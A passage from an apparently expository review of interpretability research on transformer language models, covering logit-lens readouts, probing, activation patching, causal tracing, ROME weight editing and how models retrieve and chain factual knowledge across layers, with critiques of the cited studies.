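The readout is then $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell\, x^{(\ell)})$ followed by a softmax. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. A token scores highly if, on average over many contexts, the vector would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations verbalizable.

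The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models. When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the intermediate readouts, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, they swapped the vector's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

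Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In another example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 came in the final layers. This is good evidence of a sequence across layers, but the order comes from the problem, since the model can't double the sum before computing it. It is weak evidence on whether syntax comes before meaning when neither depends on the other.

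In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked which language multilingual models use internally, and the same swaps bear on this question. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its intermediate readouts included the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This shows that the model was using these directions to choose a Chinese word. The readouts alone could not show this, because an English word might appear in them only because of how the output matrix is arranged. A direction that the lens labels in English may still represent the concept for several languages, as the shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to.

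Coherent concepts appear in the readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. Below this band the readouts are mostly noise, and above it they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may fail in the early layers. To check the lower boundary without the lens, they mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the resulting vector through the layers. In the early layers, the vector shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about the 38% mark, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's processing does seem to change there, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers don't represent meaning.

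Grammar mostly doesn't appear in these readouts. When the next word in a passage had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the top tokens at any position. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model's output was grammatical in both cases, so it must have represented the relevant property in some form that the lens doesn't detect.

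The researchers then removed the ten most active verbalizable directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy on questions like the one about spiders fell to near zero. Sentiment classification and judgements of whether a sentence is acceptable English barely changed. Verbalizable directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors, so removing them leaves most of the variance, which can still carry grammatical information. Output readouts are therefore a poor way to find which layers process syntax, because a layer may do syntactic work that the readout doesn't show.

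### Erasing, replacing and reordering

Interventions don't require the information to resemble a word. Four common kinds differ in what they pass on to the rest of the model.

| Intervention | What the remaining layers receive | What a large change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic probing | A vector without the directions that a probe reads | The model was using something along those directions |
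| Activation patching | A vector from a run on another text | The two vectors differ in something later layers use |
| Layer deletion | The stream without one layer's output | Later layers need that output or cannot cope without it |
| Layer swapping | The stream after two layers have run in reverse order | The order of these two layers matters |

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. Researchers train a probe for a property such as grammatical number, remove from each vector the part the probe relies on, and measure how the model's predictions change. With a linear probe, the removal step is the same calculation that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove a centroid, with the probe's weights in place of the centroid. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, in which case researchers have to repeat the removal. They also have to compare the damage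 with that from removing random directions, because removing any direction loses some information.

If erasing a noun's grammatical number at layer 5 harms verb agreement and erasing it at layer 20 doesn't, the model has probably used the information between those layers, even if it remains readable at layer 20. If erasure at layer 5 does no harm, the model may still use number, because a head in layer 6 might restore the information from another token. Any harm may also not come from losing number itself, since the erased direction may contain something correlated with it, such as whether the noun is a subject.

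Activation patching allows a more controlled comparison, because the two texts can differ in a single property. Take "The athletes near the manager" and "The athlete near the manager", and subtract the logit for "is" from the logit for "are" after each. Suppose the difference is 4 for the plural sentence and −3 for the singular one. If replacing one vector in the singular run with its counterpart from the plural run raises the difference to 2.25, the patch has restored

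$$\frac{2.25-(-3)}{4-(-3)} = 0.75$$

of the effect of a plural subject.

The result depends on which token one patches. In Gemma 2B's agreement circuit, the token that mattered changed at the fourteenth layer from the subject noun to the last token. Patching shows that later layers use the information in a vector, but not which layer computed it. To find the source, one has to patch the output of each layer or head separately.

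Deleting or swapping whole layers tests order more directly. Lad and colleagues used both manipulations to study stages of inference in language models. If two neighbouring layers add $u_1$ and $u_2$, the stream after them is normally

$$x + u_1(x) + u_2\big(x + u_1(x)\big)$$

Deleting the first layer leaves $x + u_2(x)$, and swapping the two gives

$$x + u_2(x) + u_1\big(x + u_2(x)\big)$$

If neither of two layers responds to what the other adds, swapping them doesn't change the result. A harmless swap is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't depend on their order, but a harmful swap is weaker evidence that it does, because each layer receives an input unlike any in its training and may produce nonsense for that reason alone.

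Redundancy can hide a layer's role too, as with GPT-2 Small's MLP layers in the indirect-object task. A drop in overall accuracy doesn't show what the removed layer contributed. To support the usual claim about layer order, researchers would need to show that disrupting lower layers mainly harms grammar while disrupting higher layers mainly harms meaning, on tests of similar difficulty.

### Word sentiment and context in GPT-2

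*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) used activation patching to test whether the lower layers of the 12-layer model detect positive and negative words and the middle layers adjust the sentiment for context, such as negation or sarcasm. It measured the effect of patching with a linear probe on the last layer, which classified sentiment with 95% accuracy.

When the paired sentences differed in one sentiment word and the patch replaced the vector at that word, the first four layers had the largest effects, which varied much less with the surrounding sentence than those of higher layers. To test the effect of context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs, such as "good" and "not good", or "haunting" applied to a horror film and to a romantic comedy. Eight types of context had their strongest effect in the last layer and the rest in the first three, so none peaked in the middle four. Summed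 over all types, the last four layers accounted for 46% of the total effect, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%.

The effect in the context test peaked even later than expected, but this may not show that the model processes context after individual words. Some of the test's pairs only exchange a positive word for a negative one, such as "wonderful" for "horrible", and these also peaked in the last layer. Nearly the same substitution therefore had its peak effect at opposite ends of the model in the two experiments, probably because the patches covered different tokens. In the lower layers, a word's sentiment is represented at that word. It reaches the end of the sentence in later layers, where a patch is close to the probe and has a strong effect. If so, the late peak shows where information arrives for the final classification rather than where the model works out the context.

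The paper also gives the number of context types as 14 in some places and 15 in others, so its percentages are approximate. The experiment measures its outcome with a probe, so it doesn't establish that GPT-2 would write anything different. It also doesn't test syntax directly, though negation depends on syntax.

### Syntactic probes and grammatical performance

If models rely on the syntax trees that probes recover, models whose trees are easier to recover might make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 encoders, decoders and encoder-decoder models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of tree probe, including Hewitt and Manning's, and used each model's best layer. For most models, Hewitt and Manning's probe did best at a layer in the first half, somewhat lower than in BERT.

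They measured grammatical performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs in which the model should give the acceptable sentence the higher probability. None of the probes predicted overall accuracy to a statistically significant degree. For Hewitt and Manning's probe, a model with 10 percentage points more correct links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and the relationship explained only about 5% of the variation between models. There was no significant relationship for subject-verb agreement either.

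The one grammatical exception was matching words like "herself" to the right noun, where two of the three probes predicted how well models perform. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this reflects syntax, because a control probe trained on something unrelated, the distances between fixed word vectors, predicted performance on irregular word forms. With many tests, a few such correlations can arise for reasons unrelated to syntax.

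They also looked at individual sentences. On three of four difficult sets, whether the probe found the link between the subject and its verb was little help in predicting whether most models got agreement right, even though this link is the crucial one for agreement. For these models, the probe found the link but the model failed, or the reverse, in about 40% to 60% of sentences.

These results undermine the inference from "the tree is most readable at this layer" to "the model depends on the tree at this layer". They don't show that models ignore syntax. Most of the models did well on BLiMP overall, which leaves little variation to explain, and the researchers did not intervene on any vectors. Two models could also both use syntactic structure but store it in forms that a linear probe can read more easily in one than in the other.

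### "John promised Mary to leave"

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares probes, the logit lens and the model's answers on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave (object control), but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is (subject control), although "Mary" is nearer to "leave". A model that always chose the nearest noun would get only the first sentence right.

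The test has 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with each kind of control. In the behavioural part, seven models either answered a question about who leaves or chose between two paraphrases. The readout used the logit lens to compare the scores of the two names at every layer. The probe was a linear classifier that used the vectors at the names and the second verb to identify the person who leaves. Results for both the readout and the probe are from the best layer only, and those for the probe are also from the best of five combinations of tokens.

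In every model, average accuracy was lowest for behaviour and highest for the probe, with the readout in between or level with one of them. The extreme case was Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy at choosing the right subject-control paraphrase was only 0.250, compared with 0.667 for the readout and 0.903 for the probe. The readout figure appears to cover both kinds of control, so the three numbers aren't strictly comparable. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 0.583 on the same task, while the probe scored 1.000. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is to leave but often fail to use that information.

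The sample is very small for such a conclusion. With only 24 subject-control sentences, 0.250 means six correct answers. Choosing the best layer also inflates two of the three measures but not the third. If a readout guessed at random on 48 sentences, independently at each of 28 layers, any one layer would get at least 32 right (0.667) about 1.5% of the time, but the best of the 28 would do so about a third of the time. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces the inflation, but choosing the best layer still favours the order that Lu and colleagues found.

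The small model's probe could also have succeeded by learning which verbs go with which answer, because all eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb, "versprach" ("promised"), and the other languages repeat verbs too. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. The largest gap is therefore weak evidence that the model had encoded the relationship.

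In the 14-billion-parameter model, a probe at a single layer still scored 0.972 on unseen verbs, which is much better evidence of encoding. But the evidence for a gap in behaviour is weaker. On a separate set of prompts that averaged over both orders of the answer options, the model's accuracy on subject-control sentences was 0.938 or 0.958, depending on the format. Its 0.583 on paraphrases may therefore reflect the order or wording of the options more than a failure to use syntax. The original question format, which lists no options, leaves a smaller gap, 0.792 against 1.000.

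Lu and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. In the small instruction-tuned model, adding vectors along the probe's direction corrected none of the 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions, as one would expect if the direction mostly identifies the verb. They then used activation patching, replacing a sentence's vectors with those from another sentence that the model had answered correctly. To exclude the effect of patching itself, they subtracted the success rate of patches taken from sentences the model had answered wrongly.

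Patching corrected the most answers at or just above the probe's best layer in two base models, but ten layers above it in two instruction-tuned models. The direction of this shift agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B came to resemble its final output later than the base version did. But its size depends on the choice of probe. The probes that did best on subject control with the default combination of tokens peaked at layers 19 and 22 instead of 16 and 17, which reduces the shift to seven and five layers. The patching experiments also started at the probe's best layer and moved upwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak.

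## Tracing and editing experiments on world knowledge

The usual claim is that the higher layers also hold world knowledge. To test this, researchers have a model complete factual sentences, then change its internal vectors or its weights. Their experiments address three questions, illustrated here with the prompt "Marie Curie came from".

| Question | What the answer would identify |
|---|---|
| Where is the fact stored? | The weights that link Curie to Poland |
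| Where does the model retrieve it? | The token and layer at which information about Poland enters the residual stream |
| Where does the model combine it with context? | The layer at which "came from" makes the model choose her country and not her profession |

The three answers can point to different layers.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold most of a transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each MLP layer as a memory made of keys and values. Without biases, the layer computes

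$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first weight matrix is a key, and the corresponding row $v_i$ of the second is its value. The function $f$ is ReLU, so if $x$ has a dot product of 2 with the first key and −1 with the second, the layer adds $2v_1$ to the stream and nothing from $v_2$. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the text.

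The formula is true of any such layer, so it doesn't show that the keys respond to anything recognisable. To find out whether they do, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer decoder trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and, for each key, found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and labelled a pattern "shallow" if it concerned wording, such as the same last word, and "semantic" if it was something like a recurring topic.

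| Layer of the key | Pattern in the texts that activate it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military, and ends with "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Something is part of a group | Semantic |
| 13 | Ends with a time range | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | Semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, while semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A larger test on 1,600 keys was consistent with this. Removing the last token of a text reduced the key's activation less in the upper layers, which suggests that those keys depend less on exact wording.

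This is decent evidence for a shift from wording to topic. But only one person labelled each key, and some labels are debatable (a text that ends with a time range has a recognisable form as well as a meaning). The 25 strongest matches in over 100 million tokens may also be unlike the texts that usually activate a key. More importantly, a key that responds to television shows need not store any facts about a particular show, so the experiment gives little evidence about where world knowledge is stored.

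The values should be more informative, since they determine what a memory adds to the prediction. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to each value, as the logit lens does to a whole vector, and checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. As with any such readout, a low match rate in the lower layers doesn't mean that they lack knowledge.

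A single memory rarely determines a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer favoured a token that none of its individual values ranked first. A fact may therefore not be stored in a single memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to the key-value view and, as its title indicates, reports that sparse autoencoders, the newer method, are only slightly more interpretable.

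### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested facts directly. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal vector.
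2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", three times as large as the embeddings' usual variation. The model loses track of the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue. They repeat this for every token and layer.

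The indirect effect of a vector is the probability that it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced a similar prompt about the Space Needle. The noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raised it to, say, 60%, the indirect effect would be 59.9 percentage points, or 65% of the probability lost to the noise.

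Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer decoder. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector raised it most at the last token of the prompt in the top layers and at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". The first result is unsurprising because the answer is computed from the prompt's last token. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15. In a decoder, this is the first token whose vector can depend on the whole name.

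The researchers restored the MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which part of the layer was responsible. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

They also restored clean vectors while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then had no effect, while those from higher layers worked nearly as well as they had without this constraint. So the low-layer vectors contained the name, but the middle MLPs still had to convert it into a form the later layers could use. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last token.

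Layer 15 of 48 is about a third of the way up, well below where world knowledge is usually claimed to be. This location is imprecise, partly because it comes from an average over many facts. In the separate MLP and attention tests, researchers also restore several neighbouring layers together, because a single layer contributes too little to have much effect.

The same two sites appear in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including the decoder Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights but was trained to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mostly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, and a late site dominated by attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts the models predicted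 with similar confidence, so their recall seems to be more spread out. In Qwen and Dream, attention in the early layers also contributed to a lesser extent, which the 2022 account does not include.

### Editing the weights

Tracing identifies vectors that carry a fact while the model runs, but facts have to be stored in the weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to rewrite single facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a store that returns a value for every key. The key $k$ is the input that $W$ receives at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. An optimisation procedure then searches for a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. ROME replaces $W$ with

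$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys found in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other facts. Suppose that $W$ and $C$ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, $k = (1,0)$ and the desired value is $v = (0,2)$. Then $\Lambda = (-1,2)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\2&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(0,2)$ for $k$ and still returns $(0,1)$ for the unrelated key $(0,1)$. But the edit also affects keys that overlap with $k$. For example, the output for $(1,1)$ changes from $(1,1)$ to $(0,3)$.

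In one test, researchers edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. The model then described him as known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. Across 7,500 false facts, the edited model nearly always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the city of the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer when the prompt asks for Seattle's landmark.

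Edits generalized best to paraphrases when made at layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that the later editing methods MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit adopted the same assumption. It tested the assumption on its own small model and found that the first MLP layer mattered more than the second, but a result from a two-layer model is weak evidence about the role of depth in a 48-layer one.

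### Does tracing show where to edit?

The results of tracing and editing matched when averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested the match fact by fact, on 652 facts that the 28-layer decoder GPT-J completes correctly. Editing methods work well on this model at layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better when the trace points more strongly to the edited layer.

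Larger tracing effects did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The first of these figures is less impressive than it sounds, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer probably predicted success well mainly because it separated the last layer from the rest, and there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But these high success rates can't fully explain why tracing added so little. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with other editing methods and when they scored edits on paraphrases. They also tried edits with other goals: erasing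 a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like the one used in tracing. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points.

Before this criticism, Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, so an edit need not target the fact's original location. The conjecture answers part of the criticism, since it explains why edits to neighbouring middle layers work about equally well, but it doesn't explain why ROME also succeeds at layer 1 or close to the top.

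Hase and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that tracing shows which vectors carry the fact during a run, whereas editing shows which weights can change the answer. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a strong addition at one layer can outweigh the others. If layers 16 to 20 together add 3 units in favour of "Seattle" and an edit at layer 6 adds 5 in favour of "Paris", the model will output "Paris", even though the original fact is still in place. ROME sets its value to have this kind of effect.

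If a fact can enter the residual stream at almost any layer, the order of the layers should matter little, but the evidence is mixed. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which swapping layers barely changed a transformer's behaviour, whereas Hase and colleagues cite one in which arbitrary swaps did great damage. This puzzle is left to future work.

The criticism seems right about storage, because a successful edit proves that a layer can supply a fact, not that it did so before the edit. The tracing results are unaffected, and they still provide evidence that models retrieve many facts at the subject, fairly low in the stack. Researchers still rely on the tracing method, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) calls it a central framework for interpreting models. However, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*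 (2026) argues in its title against a compact location for retrieval. If that is correct, an average peak would hide several separate groups of layers.

### Recall in stages

Because tracing and editing results disagreed, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the subject to the prediction in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and the answer, "Apple", is the attribute.

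Their main intervention prevents the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens within a band of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to learn what kind of attribute the prompt calls for before it collects anything about the subject. From this and further tests, Geva and colleagues describe recall as three stages:

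1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last token of the subject with many attributes.
2. Attention passes the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

To measure enrichment, they applied the output matrix to the subject's vector, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the associations were not readable at the start. Switching off ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention.

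This measure counts associations whether or not they are true. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Reading the early layers through the output matrix may also miss information, which would make the rise look steeper than it is. This problem is less likely to explain the effect of removing the early MLPs, because the researchers measured that effect at layer 40, where the readout is more reliable.

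In the last stage, extraction, at least one attention layer's output at the last token ranked the model's eventual answer first for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention heads must select the answer from many candidates rather than simply copy it, because just before extraction it was about 1,000th on average in the token ranking given by the subject's vector. Extraction also depends on enrichment, because giving the heads an early version of the subject's vector reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

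Some of the heads appear to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. This is the best support in this section for the idea that knowledge is stored in higher layers, although the calculation uses plain embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that a head receives. The review *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still places learned facts primarily in the MLP layers and cites this study in support. Its account is fair for enrichment but leaves out part of what the study found about extraction.

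The stages may also overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined heads that draw on both the subject and the relation, in prompts such as "Mike Trout plays the sport of". It found that some information about the athlete normally reaches the earlier relation tokens before the final extraction. When it blocked those tokens from reading the name, the correct sport dropped two places among the tokens that one head promoted from the relation. In the Michael Jordan prompt, the correct sport rose one place, so the effect varies between prompts.

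For a single fact, then, these models do most of the retrieval in their lower half and combine the fact with context later. The claim that "higher layers integrate world knowledge" fits these results well if it means that those layers select and use the knowledge, but badly if it means that the knowledge first becomes available there.

### Questions that need two facts

The layer at which a model retrieves a fact matters most when the model needs that fact to look up another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features for naming a capital. The Texas features and the features for naming a capital both activate features for saying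 "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The shortcut alone could not produce this result, so the model must use the intermediate state. This example was a success, but the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because the graph uses cross-layer features, it also does not show exactly how deep in the model each step occurs.

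Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured depth on a much larger set of questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge, before it can reach Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then inserted vectors from the remaining prompts into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. The table gives the average layer at which a name first appeared in those descriptions, for questions the model answered correctly.

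| Model (layers) | Bridge, at "Imagine" | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at the last token, which supports a sequence of two lookups. The middle column is less consistent with this sequence. In three of the models, the bridge becomes readable at the last token only after the answer does, so the name itself may not have to reach that token. These figures are averages over partly different questions, and each name appeared in only some of the cases. The method could also make retrieval seem too early, because when the researchers insert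 an early vector for "Imagine" into a low layer, the layers above may then look up the performer.

Two-step questions also seem to depend more on the upper MLPs than single-fact questions do. In all six models, MLP outputs at the last token ranked the predicted word first more often than attention outputs did. The gap was largest in LLaMA 2 13B, where MLP outputs did so for 68.5% of correctly answered questions and attention outputs for 28.8%. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2 XL. The two results come from different models as well as different kinds of questions, but a second lookup would explain the contrast, since only the higher layers remain once the model has found the bridge entity.

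This may be why models fail some questions even though they can output each of the two facts separately. If the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layers 5 to 10 and Lennon's name first emerges in layer 12, it emerges too late for those weights to use it. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking a vector from a later layer, putting it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and running the model from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token, at least one such move produced the right answer.

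These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The bridge also appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones in only four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. Still, the explanation fits a simpler remedy, having the model write out its reasoning, which Biran and colleagues expect to work much better in practice. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters again at the embeddings, and every layer is available for the second lookup.
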